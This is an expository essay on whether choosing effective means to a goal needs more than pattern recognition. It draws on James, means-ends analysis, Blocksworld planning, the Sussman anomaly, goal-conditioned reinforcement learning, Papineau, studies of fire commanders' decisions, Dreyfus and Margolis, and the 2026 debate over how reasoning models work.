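# Whether choosing effective means to a goal requires more than pattern recognition

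## What is being asked

A driver on her way to work can choose a road in two ways. On most mornings she turns left at the crossroads out of habit, because the morning looks like all the others. One morning the bridge is shut. She remembers that a lane past the mill joins the main road on the far side of the river, works out that it would make her twenty minutes late, compares that with waiting for the bridge to open, and takes the lane. She has never driven to work that way, so she has no habit to follow.

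Philosophers, psychologists and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether choosing effective means to a goal and recognizing patterns are different abilities. In 1890, the psychologist William James took the choice of means to future ends as the mark of mind. Others argue that this choice is a richer form of recognition. On their view, a driver who takes a lane around a closed road has met closed roads before and knows what to do about them. Practice also blurs the distinction, since after a week of the closure she will take the lane without thinking.

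### Goals, means and ways of choosing

A goal is a condition that an agent (a person, an animal or a program) acts to bring about, such as being at the office by nine. A means is an action or sequence of actions that helps bring the condition about. Means selection is choosing an action because one expects it to contribute to a goal. A driver who turns left on an ordinary morning uses a means to reach the office but does not select it in this sense, because she does not consider where the turn leads.

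Search means generating possible actions, or sequences of them, and comparing where they lead. Look-ahead requires only representing later states or actions before choosing the present action. A driver who pictures a lane before turning into it has looked ahead, but she has searched only if she also compared it with an alternative. Search and look-ahead both need a world model, which is stored information used to predict what follows from an action in a given state. The driver's world model is her memory of which lanes join which roads.

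A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation, or for each pair of situation and goal. It can be a list of habits or a procedure that runs a long search before every answer, so knowing that a system has a policy is not enough to know how it chooses. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the training of programs by reward, distinguish model-free from model-based choice. Model-free choice relies on stored values, numbers that summarize how well each action tends to turn out, while model-based choice uses a world model to work out consequences.

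The difference is clearest when the goal changes. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) illustrate this with Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by hopping across moving ice floes. They ask the reader to imagine playing for the lowest possible score, for as many fish as possible, or to beat a friend by so little that the friend is not embarrassed. Someone who understands how the floes, fish and bears behave can start on any of these immediately. A purely model-free player would have to train again, because its stored values all refer to the ordinary score. A policy that takes the goal as an input falls in between, since it can serve many goals, provided its training covered them or similar ones.

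### Two senses of pattern recognition

Much of the disagreement comes from the phrase "pattern recognition". Christopher Bishop's textbook *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* describes it as automatically finding regularities in data and using them "to take actions such as classifying the data into different categories". In the book's example, the input is a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit, represented as 784 numbers, and the output is the identity of the digit. Kevin Murphy's textbook *Machine Learning* uses the term more narrowly, as another name for classification, where the output is one of a fixed set of labels. Neither usage restricts how the output is produced from the input.

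Pattern recognition in the wide sense is any learned mapping from inputs to outputs, however the outputs are computed. In the narrow sense, it is responding to a situation based on its similarity to earlier cases, without working out the consequences of the response.

Suppose a trained neural network, somewhere in its layers, generates several possible moves, predicts what would follow from each and picks the best. It is still a learned mapping, so in the wide sense it only recognises patterns, as does every trained network. If "pattern recognition" is used in that sense, a single trained network that chooses means well makes it true by definition that pattern recognition is enough, and false that choosing means requires more. No discovery about how the network does it could change that.

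If pattern recognition is understood in the narrow sense, the question is substantive. A system that only matches the present to the past might choose effective means widely, only in situations close to those it has met, or not at all. Much depends on what counts as "likeness". Two mornings can be alike in their traffic and weather, or alike in that the same road leads to the office. If likeness can include "the same action would reach the goal here", every successful choice becomes a response to likeness, and the narrow sense becomes the wide one. The second half of the definition rules this out, because a driver who has to work out where the roads lead before she can see that two mornings are alike is doing more than recognising.

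Some cases are hard to classify, such as deep Q-learning. In this model-free method, a network learns to estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible afterwards. The program then takes the action with the highest estimate. This sounds like means selection, because the estimate is about consequences. But the network need not represent any particular consequence when the program chooses, and its estimate for a new state depends on how similar that state is to states in its training. On balance this is recognition in the narrow sense, but it is recognition of what has led to reward, and someone who thinks recognition is enough can fairly ask what else a chooser needs.

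Lake and colleagues make a related distinction between statistical pattern recognition, which treats prediction as primary, and model-building, which treats models of the world as primary and uses them to explain, imagine and plan. The question here is slightly different, because having a world model does not amount to choosing means to a goal. An astronomer with an excellent model of the moon's orbit can predict eclipses without choosing anything. Lake and colleagues' distinction also does not separate neural networks from other programs. They point out that some of the network research of the 1980s was closer to model-building than to pattern recognition.

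### Three readings of "requires more"

With the narrow sense fixed, "choosing means requires more than pattern recognition" can still make three different claims.

The question may be about the standard of success. A digit reader is correct when its label matches the digit in the image, regardless of what anyone wants. A turn at a crossroads is correct only relative to a goal, since turning left may lead to the office but not the station. Someone who means only that the choice is judged against a goal leaves open how the chooser arrived at it. A driver can meet that standard by blindly following a colleague's written directions.

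The question may be about the computation. On this reading, the chooser has to work out where at least some of the available actions lead and choose by comparing the results. It does not matter whether this happens in a brain, on paper, or in the layers of a network that nobody designed for the purpose.

The claim may instead be that choosing well requires a planning mechanism separate from whatever does the recognising. Some chess programs are built this way, with a trained network that rates positions and a hand-written search routine that decides which positions to look at.

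A person can accept one of these claims and reject another. Someone might agree that means must reach the goal but think that rich enough pattern recognition will find means that do. Someone else might think that choosing means requires comparing their consequences, but that a single network can learn to do this without a separate planning component. A separate component does not guarantee comparison either, because a program's "planner" could just retrieve the stored plan for the most similar earlier problem. So reaching the goal is weak evidence about what computation a system used, and failing to find a planning module in a network is weak evidence that the network does not plan.

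"Requires" could also mean necessary in principle or only necessary in practice. A complete list of the right action for every situation and goal would make comparing options unnecessary at the moment of choice. Few people deny that such a list is possible in principle. The usual objection is that it would be far too long to write down or learn.

### Blocksworld

Blocksworld is a puzzle in which an agent moves labelled blocks one at a time from a starting arrangement to a goal arrangement. In *Blocks World*, Slaney and Thiébaux concede that it has little direct practical significance, but call it by far the most frequent example in the AI planning literature since the 1960s. They defend their long study of it by arguing that researchers need to learn why planning problems are hard, and that a simple artificial domain allows both theorems and systematic experiments.

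*On the complexity of blocks-world planning* (Gupta and Nau, 1992) gives the rules of the best-known version. It has a finite number of equal-sized cubic blocks and a table with room for all of them. Each block stands on the table or on exactly one other block, and has at most one block on top of it. A block with nothing on it is clear. The only action is to move one clear block onto the table or onto another clear block. A problem consists of a starting arrangement and a goal, which lists conditions that must hold at the end, such as "A is on B". A plan is a sequence of moves that leads from the starting arrangement to one that meets the goal, and it is optimal if no other plan is shorter.

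The classic example has three blocks, A, B and C. At the start, C sits on A, and A and B stand on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The solution is to move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. No shorter plan exists, because every block starts out of place and has to move at least once.

The example is useful because of its first move, for which there are three legal options. Putting B onto C achieves half of the goal immediately, but it is the worst option because it leaves A at the bottom of the pile, which the agent must then take apart. The shortest plan that begins this way has five moves. Moving C onto B leads to a four-move plan. Moving C to the table achieves no part of the goal but leads to the three-move plan. An agent that picks the move whose result looks most like the goal therefore picks the worst one. It can avoid this mistake by comparing where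 the moves lead, which is a small search.

An agent can also solve the puzzle without search, by following a simple rule that Gupta and Nau describe. If a clear block can go straight to its final place, on top of blocks that are already in theirs, the agent moves it there. If a clear block is out of place and the goal does not put it on any other block, the agent moves it to the table. Otherwise, the agent puts any clear block that is out of place on the table. Applied to the three blocks, the rule gives the three-move solution without comparing alternatives. It is a policy for pairs of situation and goal. An agent that follows it is not matching the present case to earlier ones either, so there are ways of choosing other than recognition and search. Gupta and Nau did the working out in advance, when they proved that the rule solves every solvable problem with a plan at most twice as long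 as the shortest.

Finding the shortest plan is harder because of what Gupta and Nau call deadlocks. Suppose that block A has to end up above E, which is now under D, while D has to end up above C, which is now under A. Neither block can move to its final position until the other has moved, so one of them needs an extra move to the table. When several deadlocks overlap, moving the right block to the table may resolve more than one of them, but the rule doesn't specify which block that is. Gupta and Nau prove that finding optimal plans is NP-hard, so no known method handles every case without the work growing explosively in the worst ones. Whether an agent "can do Blocksworld" therefore depends on whether it has to find the shortest plan or just any plan that works.

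The puzzle also shows how long a complete list of answers would be. Three blocks have 13 possible arrangements, which give 169 pairs of start and finish. Five blocks have 501 arrangements and about 250,000 pairs. Ten blocks have nearly 59 million arrangements and far more pairs.

Researchers still use Blocksworld, with small changes to the rules, to test planning in language models, which are programs trained to predict text. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) states the rules in plain English and splits each move into two actions, picking a block up and putting it down, so the three-move solution takes six actions. *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) splits moves the same way, for a robotic gripper, and limits the number of places on the table. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) keeps each move whole and uses five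 blocks.

### The dispute in 2026

The current debate is mostly about reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long stretch of intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before the answer. In May 2026, one such model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a long-open question posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, an essay in Quanta Magazine, describes two accounts of what these models do. Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, has a working hypothesis that they perform "approximate retrieval" from their training text, which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI holds that "the model is reasoning like a human would".

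Reasoning is broader than choosing means. Deciding which lemma to try in order to prove a theorem is choosing a means, but checking that one line of a proof follows from another is not. Still, the three readings show that Bubeck and Kambhampati disagree about the computation. They agree about the standard, since both accept that the models produce correct and important results. Neither thinks that a reasoning model working alone contains a special extra part. Bubeck is emphatic that this model did not rely on outside proof-checking software, though Kambhampati stresses that other systems do combine a model with such software.

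Bubeck advises reading the chain of thought, but Quanta Magazine notes that OpenAI released a rewritten summary of it. Even the raw text might not settle much, because researchers disagree about whether a chain of thought reflects what goes on inside the model. Bubeck finds it more productive to discuss what the models can do than why they can do it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks the reasons matter for trust, particularly in fields where nobody can check an answer the way they can check a proof.

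Mitchell discusses the same problem in a July 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*. She describes a student who has memorised a textbook problem and its solution without grasping the principle, and who fails when the teacher alters the problem slightly. Psychologists call this performance without competence. She also cites Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that tapped out the answers to sums by reading the faces of the people who asked. The natural check is to change the problem and see whether the solver still succeeds. Mitchell says this is hard to do with the newest models because nobody outside the companies knows what the training data contained. She is also unsure what "transfer" to a new case means for a system trained on nearly all written mathematics.

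## The case that choosing means is a separate ability

William James contrasts iron filings with Romeo. Filings fly to a nearby magnet and stick to it, but if a card covers the magnet's poles, they press against the card forever and never pass around its sides. Air bubbles rising through water into an upturned jar likewise stay lodged under its bottom, although a short way down and round the rim would free them. James writes that Romeo wants Juliet as the filings want the magnet, but if a wall separates them, he climbs it or finds another way round. A live frog under the same jar also explores until it finds the rim. Romeo keeps the same end and changes his path as often as he has to, while the filings follow a fixed path that may or may not end at the magnet.

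For James, pursuing future ends and choosing means to them are "the mark and criterion of the presence of mentality". The test is to change the conditions. An intelligent agent then acts differently to reach the same end, while a lifeless thing ends up somewhere else. Physiologists of the time tried this on frogs. If an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If the experimenter then amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left one. Pflüger and Lewes, whom James cites, argued that a mere mechanism would not do this, just as the trigger for one barrel of a shotgun does not fire the other barrel when the first is empty.

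James does not endorse their conclusion, and he raises a difficulty for his own criterion. A frog with only its spinal cord left wipes away acid with movements so regular that he compares them to a jumping-jack's. A frog without its cerebral hemispheres can still find its way out from under a glass bell. A man who hears the conductor call "All aboard!" runs for the train. If he stumbles, his hands shoot out to break the fall, and if a cinder enters his eye, the lid closes. James counts the running as voluntary, the closing of the eyelid as a reflex and the movement of the hands as something in between. But all these acts suit an end, and an observer who sees only the behaviour might be unable to sort them. He notes that some writers therefore credit even the lowest reflexes with feeling, while others conclude that voluntary acts too suit their ends through mechanism alone.

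Any agent's act can suit an end because the agent chose it for that end, or because evolution or training left behind a response that usually works. Changing the conditions separates these possibilities only if nothing in the agent's past prepared it for the change. The frog's use of its left foot, for example, may be a second reflex that takes over when the first one fails. Experimenters have since made the test stricter by changing an animal's goal or blocking its route. Showing that choosing means differs from recognition in the narrow sense requires cases that no stock of learned responses could handle. Four arguments are meant to provide such cases, and they are easier to judge by referring to an explicit procedure for choosing means.

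### Means-ends analysis

In the late 1950s, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon devised such a procedure, called means-ends analysis, and with J. C. Shaw they built it into a program, the General Problem Solver. Lake and colleagues note that Newell and Simon offered the program both as an AI algorithm and as a model of human problem solving, which they then tested in experiments. The procedure works as follows:

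1. Compare the current state with the goal and find a difference between them. If there are several, start with the most important.
2. Find an operator, meaning an action the program knows about, that reduces differences of that kind.
3. If the operator can be applied now, apply it and return to the first step with the new state.
4. If it cannot, adopt the missing conditions as a subgoal and run the whole procedure on that subgoal.
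5. If an attempt leads nowhere, go back and try another operator or another difference.

The philosopher David Papineau opens *The Evolution of Means-End Reasoning* (2001) with a train of thought that mostly fits this scheme. He wakes up needing a haircut, and if he doesn't get it this morning he will have to wait two weeks. The barber down the road would want to talk philosophy, so he chooses one in Camden Town. The tube will be crowded and the day is fine, so he decides to walk, which means putting on his shoes and having breakfast straight away. The initial difference is the length of his hair, and the operator that reduces it is a visit to a barber. The visit requires him to be in Camden, so his location becomes the next difference. He can reduce that difference by walking, which requires shoes.

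Some of his thinking goes beyond the scheme, because he compares two barbers, and two ways of travelling, by their other effects. A program using means-ends analysis picks an operator because it reduces a difference, and looks for another only when that one fails. This is still means selection, since the program chooses the action for its expected contribution to the goal, but it may involve very little comparison.

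The procedure still involves recognition. The General Problem Solver found its operators in a table, supplied in advance, that linked kinds of difference to actions. Looking up an entry is a response to a familiar kind of situation, and people who think recognition is enough base much of their argument on such if-then rules. STRIPS, a later planning program from the Stanford Research Institute, needed no table because it inspected what each operator would change. Whatever goes beyond recognition in the General Problem Solver is in the steps around the lookup, which are setting a subgoal, keeping track of what it is for, and returning to the main goal afterwards.

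### Different goals in the same situation

A person at a crossroads should turn left for the office and right for the station, though the crossroads looks the same in both cases. A system that responds to situations by their similarity to earlier ones gives the same response whenever the situation is the same, so it cannot choose well for both goals.

The changed goals in Frostbite are an example of this. In what Lake and colleagues call statistical pattern recognition, learning means finding features that examples share, such as a label or a value. Values learned for one goal don't show how to reach another, so they predict that the DQN, a network trained on Atari games by deep Q-learning, would perform very badly if the goal changed, unless someone retrained it. A player who builds a model of the game avoids this problem, because they can use the same predictions to work out which events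 suit any goal.

One objection is that the system can take the goal as an input. An ordinary policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in state s. In a goal-conditioned policy, π(a|s,g), that probability also depends on the goal g. The overview *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) describes how a single network can estimate values for all pairs of state and goal, alongside a policy that transfers behaviour from one goal to another. A textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), compares a goal-conditioned policy with one that imitates an expert pursuing a particular reward. According to the textbook, the goal-conditioned policy should cope better with unseen goals because it learns "a flexible mapping from states and goals to actions".

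The objection succeeds against the argument as stated. "Crossroads, office" and "crossroads, station" are different inputs, so a recogniser can respond to them differently. It is less clear how it will respond to a goal that was absent from its training. Lake and colleagues anticipated the objection and replied that networks which adapt their outputs to a specified goal need substantial training or reconfiguration for each new task, while people need little or none. They were writing about the networks of 2016, and how far their reply holds depends on which new goals are considered.

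Some goals can't be expressed in the usual form. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) explains that researchers typically draw goals from the possible states and reward the agent only for reaching its current goal state. But one of the Frostbite goals is to touch every ice floe on the screen exactly once, and no single screen shows whether a player has done that, because it depends on the whole path. A sentence can express such a goal, but a network that takes the sentence as input may still be unable to act on it.

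Other goals fit the input but are far from those seen in training. *Dual Goal Representations* (2025) treats generalisation to such goals as a design aim, and proposes that a good encoding of a goal should keep everything the best policy needs and discard everything irrelevant to reaching the goal. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that no agent can keep a non-trivial guarantee of success uniformly over a universal set of goals, which includes arbitrarily complex combinations of goals. The proof covers any agent whose actions depend on its history and its goal, including agents that plan, so it gives planners no advantage over goal-conditioned policies.

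Several systems that take the goal as an input also compute the consequences of actions. In *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025), the set of available actions changes from one planning problem to the next, so the learned policy assigns probabilities to next states instead of actions. Using the policy therefore requires a one-step look-ahead to find which states can come next. In *World-Model Policy Arbiter for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), several goal-conditioned policies each propose a candidate, and an arbiter ranks the candidates by scoring the future states it predicts for each. In one version, the scorer is an unmodified value network from one of the competing policies. Comparing the candidates this way is search, though the score for each predicted state is a learned estimate. These designs show that some researchers find computing consequences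 worthwhile, but not that a policy must do so to serve many goals.

So a single list of responses to situations is not enough, because the choice must also depend on the goal. The argument doesn't show how a network handles an unfamiliar goal. The network may blend its responses to similar goals, or it may have learned to work out internally where actions lead. Only the first is recognition in the narrow sense, though both would produce the same behavior on familiar goals.

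### Means that nobody has tried before

Recognition supplies a response from earlier cases. But people sometimes choose a means that, as far as they know, no one has used for that end, as the driver does in taking the lane past the mill. None of the earlier cases they know contains that means, so something other than recognition must have supplied it.

Papineau (2001), in *The Evolution of Means-End Cognition; Why Animals Cannot Think*, made a biological version of this argument. He claimed that other animals use only means that they or their ancestors have already used to reach the same end, whereas humans can learn by observation that a new means leads to something they want. He later illustrated the idea with a story about monkeys at a research station in Puerto Rico. Their trainers sometimes put coconuts in the campfire, where they burst open and exposed the flesh. One monkey somehow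 learned to do this too, but even then the others did not. A person could learn it just from seeing a coconut fall from a tree into a fire. Papineau heard the story third-hand and uses it only to explain the logic.

In *Human Minds*, Papineau withdraws the claim that this ability separates humans from other animals. He presents the paper as an account of a failure, and how that failure came about is directly relevant to the argument from novelty.

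He first imagines a primate that shakes apple trees when it is hungry and throws apples at predators when it is threatened. If each habit is only a disposition to act, the primate will not shake a tree when a predator appears and it has no apples. It has the information that shaking yields apples and that apples repel predators, but it cannot combine the two. A pure recogniser seems to be in this position. Ordinary association, however, can extend a habit to new circumstances. A dog that has learned that a bell precedes food will approach when it hears the bell, even though approaching at a bell has never before led to food for the dog or its ancestors. But the dog has approached food and then eaten it before, so only the circumstance is new.

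Animals can go further because they come to want things that have preceded something they already wanted. Suppose hunger has taught the primate to want apples for their own sake, and to shake trees whenever it wants apples. If a predator also makes it want apples, it will shake the tree and so find a new means to safety. Papineau uses this idea to explain an experiment by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, in which thirsty rats pulled a chain that had previously brought them sugar water only when they were hungry. The rats did this only after they had been given a chance to drink the sugar water while thirsty.

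Dickinson concluded that the rats manipulate something like sentences in their heads. Papineau agrees that they make an inference but thinks two linked dispositions are enough: thirst triggers a desire for sugar water, and that desire triggers pulling the chain. If he is right, a new means can emerge from old responses without the animal comparing where its actions would lead. The argument's last premise is then the weak one, because earlier cases can contain the parts of a new means even though they may not contain the means itself.

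Learning by observation is harder to explain by association, because the watcher has neither performed the act nor received the reward. Papineau's counterexample is the Japanese quail, which copies another bird's pecking or stepping on a treadle only if it has seen that bird get food for it. The quail must also be hungry while it watches. That would be odd if the quail were storing a fact about treadles for later use, but it makes sense if seeing another bird eat reinforces an urge to mimic. Papineau mentions other explanations, such as that a well-fed quail pays no attention, and leaves it to experiments to decide between them.

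On Papineau's account, the standard mechanisms of association can only connect actions that the animal or its ancestors have performed with results that they have experienced, so they can't explain how someone learns a means to an end by watching a coconut fall. He still thinks that learning means by observation was a crucial step in evolution, and that language later opened causal knowledge to unlimited logical manipulation. But he also expects each new ability to feed into older systems of control instead of replacing them, which complicates any attempt to use his work to defend a wholly separate faculty for choosing means.

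Lake and colleagues give a human example of learning by watching. Two of them watched two minutes of expert Frostbite play on video and, after at most 20 minutes of practice, reached scores comparable to or better than a professional gamer's average. After about 924 hours of play, the DQN scored less than a tenth of the professional's score in a controlled test. Improved versions later reached 83 and 96 percent of the professional's score, also after long training. A reviewer objected that people come to the game with years of related experience while the DQN starts from nothing, and Lake and colleagues agreed.

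The reviewer's point supports the view that pattern recognition is enough, since recognition draws on related experience. But anyone who holds this view must still explain how pieces of experience from different places are combined in the right order. Means-ends analysis does this by making the missing conditions for one action the goal of the next, while association does it only where the pieces are already linked.

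### Steps that interfere with each other

Whether a step helps depends on which other steps the plan still needs. Comparing a situation with earlier ones, or with the goal, shows at most what the step usually achieves. An agent that relies on these comparisons alone will therefore sometimes take a familiar step that spoils the plan. To avoid this reliably, an agent must consider the steps together.

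The standard example is the Sussman anomaly, a three-block problem from Blocksworld that Gerald Sussman identified during his doctoral research. Block C starts on A, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. A planner that looks for differences between the current state and the goal finds two, and the obvious course is to remove them one at a time. The table below lists the moves when the planner starts with either subgoal and when it works on both together.

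| Move | A on B first | B on C first | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C to the table | B onto C | C to the table |
| 2 | A onto B | B to the table | B onto C |
| 3 | A to the table | C to the table | A onto B |
| 4 | B onto C | B onto C | |
| 5 | A onto B | A onto B | |

If the planner starts by putting A on B, it needs two moves. It then has to take A off again, move B onto C, and put A back on B. If it starts by putting B on C, it needs one move, but then at least four more to meet both goals, because A is under both other blocks. If it worked only on getting A onto B at that stage, it would put A on B while B was still on the table, and would need seven moves in all.

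The three-move plan interrupts work on one subgoal to achieve the other. Its first and last moves serve A on B, and its middle move serves B on C (Dyer, *CS 540 Lecture Notes*). Tate (1975) explains why early planners missed this plan. STRIPS relied on what Sussman called a linear assumption, that goals can be achieved one after another in the order given. It could reverse the order, but in this problem the subgoals interfere in either order. Sacerdoti (1975), in *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans*, proposed leaving the order of actions open until something forces it. In this problem, because a block cannot move with another on top of it, C must come off A before B goes onto C, and B must go onto C before A goes onto B. These two constraints fix the order of all three moves.

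The anomaly shows that a sensible-looking step can be wrong, but it gives less support to the claim that recognition cannot solve such problems. The programs that had trouble with it were planners, so a separate planning mechanism does not by itself protect against interference. Gupta and Nau's rule finds the three-move plan without comparing alternatives, and an agent that has met the problem once can recognise it the next time. Sussman's *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* describes his program HACKER, which relies partly on such memory. The program keeps a library of procedures indexed by type of problem, tries those first, and writes a new one only if none applies.

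The argument succeeds only if there are more kinds of interference than any agent could have met. Larger Blocksworld problems plausibly meet this condition, because their deadlocks overlap in so many ways. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, but this is as much a problem for planners as for recognisers, so it does not settle whether the argument succeeds. However, a planner can use extra time on a harder case, unlike an agent with a fixed response to each case.

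### Judging by the outcome

A final argument is that choosing means is a separate ability from recognising patterns because it has a different standard of success. A pattern recogniser is right when its output fits the examples it learned from. But a means is right when it brings about the goal, even if it resembles nothing done before.

The first premise is too strong. A recogniser that labels a handwritten seven as a one is wrong even if its training examples favoured that label. The examples are evidence for the right label, just as past successes are evidence for the right means. An agent can also meet the outcome standard without choosing anything. Natural selection could have tested the frog's wiping movement by its results over many generations, and a frog that inherits the movement need not expect any result from it.

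Researchers can even turn outcomes into examples. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* describes agents that learn by imitating their own earlier runs. Each run counts as a successful example of reaching the states it reached, whatever the agent's goal was. If a robot tries to push a cup to the left edge of a table but sends it to the right, the run becomes an example of how to move a cup to the right. When earlier runs happened to reach a goal, an agent can learn to reach it by learning to fit those examples.

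Copying successful examples can fail when the success depended on luck. If a driver runs a red light and arrives early, an imitator trying to arrive early may run the light too. This fault comes from copying, and other forms of pattern recognition need not have it. Deep Q-learning, for example, learns the average total reward to expect from an action, so it would also count the mornings when running the light ended in a crash.

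Recognition has more difficulty with goals that no earlier run has reached. Frostbite awards points for each active ice floe the player lands on, and Lake and colleagues observe that these points give the DQN the subgoals it needs for building the igloo. Without them, the network would have to act at random until it happened to build an igloo, because only then would it receive a reward to learn from. A person can work out that the aim is to build the igloo, and start on it, without a reward for each piece. Random play would eventually build one too, so the person's advantage is only practical, but it is large in a game with a short time limit and many ways to die.

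## The case that recognition is enough

Herbert Simon, who helped devise means-ends analysis, also argued that much of what experts do is recognition. In *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992), he imagines a cook who is asked how long a new dish should stay in the oven. She answers promptly, then adds that she has no systematic rule and just uses her intuition. Simon thinks she has described expert performance correctly. A cue in the situation gives her access to information in memory, and that information supplies the answer. Intuition, he writes, is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". It seems mysterious only because people have no conscious access to the process, just as they recognise a friend without being able to list the features they go by.

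People who think recognition is enough extend this account from the cook's answer to choice in general. They agree that people find effective means to their goals, but they think that someone with enough experience simply sees what to do, and that comparing alternatives is either rare or itself a form of recognition.

### Fire commanders

The best-known evidence that comparison is rare comes from firefighting. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 fire officers, who averaged 23 years' experience, about 32 incidents that had challenged them. Each officer told the story from beginning to end. The interviewers then drew up a timeline and asked about each decision point, a moment when at least two courses of action were open. If an officer could not think of an alternative, they asked what a foolish novice might have done,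 and sometimes suggested an alternative themselves. They first pressed for an account of deliberate comparison, and looked for another kind only if the officer could not give one.

The table shows how the researchers classified the 156 decision points. The officers at one fire, which burned for almost a week at an oil pumping station, had little experience of anything like it, so the table lists that fire separately.

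| How the officer decided | Pumping station | All other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the situation to a familiar type, or to a remembered case | 10 | 117 |
| Compared options | 8 | 10 |
| Constructed a new option | 4 | 7 |

Officers compared options at 18 of the 156 decision points (elsewhere the researchers give the number as 16). They made 78 percent of their decisions in less than a minute. Only three decisions drew on a particular earlier incident. In one, an officer saw a billboard above a burning building, remembered one that had fallen, and moved the crowd back. Klein and colleagues suggest that after hundreds of house fires, the separate memories merge into a prototype, a general picture of how such fires go and what to do about them.

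In one case, an officer sprayed water on a fire at the back of a house, but it did not have the effect he expected. He noticed the house getting very hot and very quiet. He did not know what was happening, but he ordered his crew out. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but the researchers think he responded to the way the heat, the quiet and the water's effect departed from the usual pattern. If they are right, he found an effective means of saving his crew without working out what would happen if they stayed.

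Officers seem to have relied less on recognition at the pumping station, where they had less experience to draw on. They compared or constructed options at 12 of the 22 decision points there, against 17 of 134 elsewhere. But they also had more time at the pumping station and usually deliberated in groups, so lack of experience may not be the whole explanation.

An officer who recalled no alternative in an interview may still have weighed one without noticing, or have forgotten it, since many of the incidents had happened months or years earlier. The researchers accept that introspection is indirect evidence. They also did not formally check whether two people would classify the same decision alike.

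More importantly, their own account, the recognition-primed decision model, includes more than recognition. In the model, an officer who matches a situation to a prototype first thinks of the most typical action. If the match is good, he carries it out. If something is unusual, he often imagines how the action would go, then uses it, changes it or moves on to the next one.

One commander had to rescue a semi-conscious woman who was hanging from the supports of a sign below a highway overpass. He thought of the standard harness, but it fastens from the front and she was face down. He imagined turning her over and saw that this would endanger her and his crew. He rejected a rescue strap for similar reasons, couldn't think of a simple way to use it differently, and settled on a ladder belt, which firefighters wear to secure themselves to their ladders. He decided in less than a minute and never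 compared two options with each other. But his decision involved look-ahead, because he rejected the harness for what he expected it to lead to, and means selection, because he chose the belt for what it would contribute to the rescue.

The belt turned out to be too big, and the woman slipped through it and fell into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander later realised that he could have tied a rope to her wrists, but ropes were no longer used as rescue equipment and he had not thought of it. He had found most of his options through recognition, and imagining the consequences could only help him judge options he had already thought of.

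### Finding where to look

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that finding the options worth considering was the hard part of chess too. His *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) quotes a chess player thinking aloud. The player first notices that one of his opponent's rooks is undefended, and only then works out that if he pushes a pawn and the bishop retreats, he can give check with his queen and win the rook. Dreyfus calls the first step "zeroing in" and the second "counting out". The chess programs of the time could only count out, and they played badly.

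Dreyfus argues that zeroing in is a different process from counting out. In zeroing in, cues from the whole board, at the edge of the player's awareness, make one area look promising or dangerous. An obvious objection is that zeroing in is just counting out done quickly and unconsciously. Dreyfus replies that if the unconscious counting is fast and accurate, it is hard to see why the player stops at the rook and continues slowly and consciously. If it is inaccurate, it is hard to see what a conscious version of the same process would add.

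The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because there could be a reason to switch even if both were the same kind of process: a quick, rough count could pick out an area, and a slow, careful one could then check it. But Dreyfus also cites an estimate by Newell, Shaw and Simon that human players consider far fewer than 100 positions before a move, which leaves little room for checking every piece in turn.

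Dreyfus makes a similar complaint about the General Problem Solver. For some logic problems, Newell, Shaw and Simon had sorted the twelve operators into eight "essential" ones, which make large changes to an expression, and four "inessential" ones, so that a program could plan with the essential ones first. Dreyfus argues that seeing what is essential is the insight that needs explaining, and that the programmers had supplied it.

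His argument supports the view that planning depends on recognition, but not that recognition is enough. He says that chess involves both kinds of behaviour, and the player in his example still has to count out what happens after the pawn moves. Simon also accepts both. He thinks a master relies almost entirely on recognition when playing many weaker opponents at once, but looks ahead a good deal in a tournament.

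### Margolis on judgment

In *Patterns, Thinking, and Cognition* (1987), Howard Margolis treats all thinking as pattern recognition, which he regards as "intrinsically a-logical". In a review of the book, the psychologist Dominic Massaro explains that Margolis wants to reduce rule-following to pattern recognition.

Margolis divides cognition into seven levels. The lowest is simple feedback, as in a moth that flies towards a light. The next four are pattern recognition, learning, choice (such as fight or flight) and judgment, which is internalized choice. The sixth is reasoning, which is judgment plus language, and the highest is calculation, which includes logic and mathematics. Each new ability can reuse existing structures, so none requires a radically new one. Margolis distinguishes intuitive "seeing-that" from analytical "reasoning-why" without drawing a sharp line between them.

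If the ladder is right, animals chose between actions long before anyone reasoned about them. But the ladder describes where abilities came from, and old abilities can do something new when they are combined.

Much of Margolis's evidence comes from errors. In one experiment, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Margolis thinks they are sensibly answering a different question, about which description is more believable. He expects the error to disappear if people have to say which statement is more likely to win them $10, but Massaro notes that Margolis presents no results.

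Massaro has a stronger objection to how Margolis treats another task, in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. He argues that Margolis's hypothesis predicts nothing, because for any selection people might make, Margolis finds an everyday situation that would justify it. The claim that people choose means by recognition could have the same problem. If any successful choice can count afterwards as a match to some pattern, no experiment could show that the claim is false.

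### Search built out of recognitions

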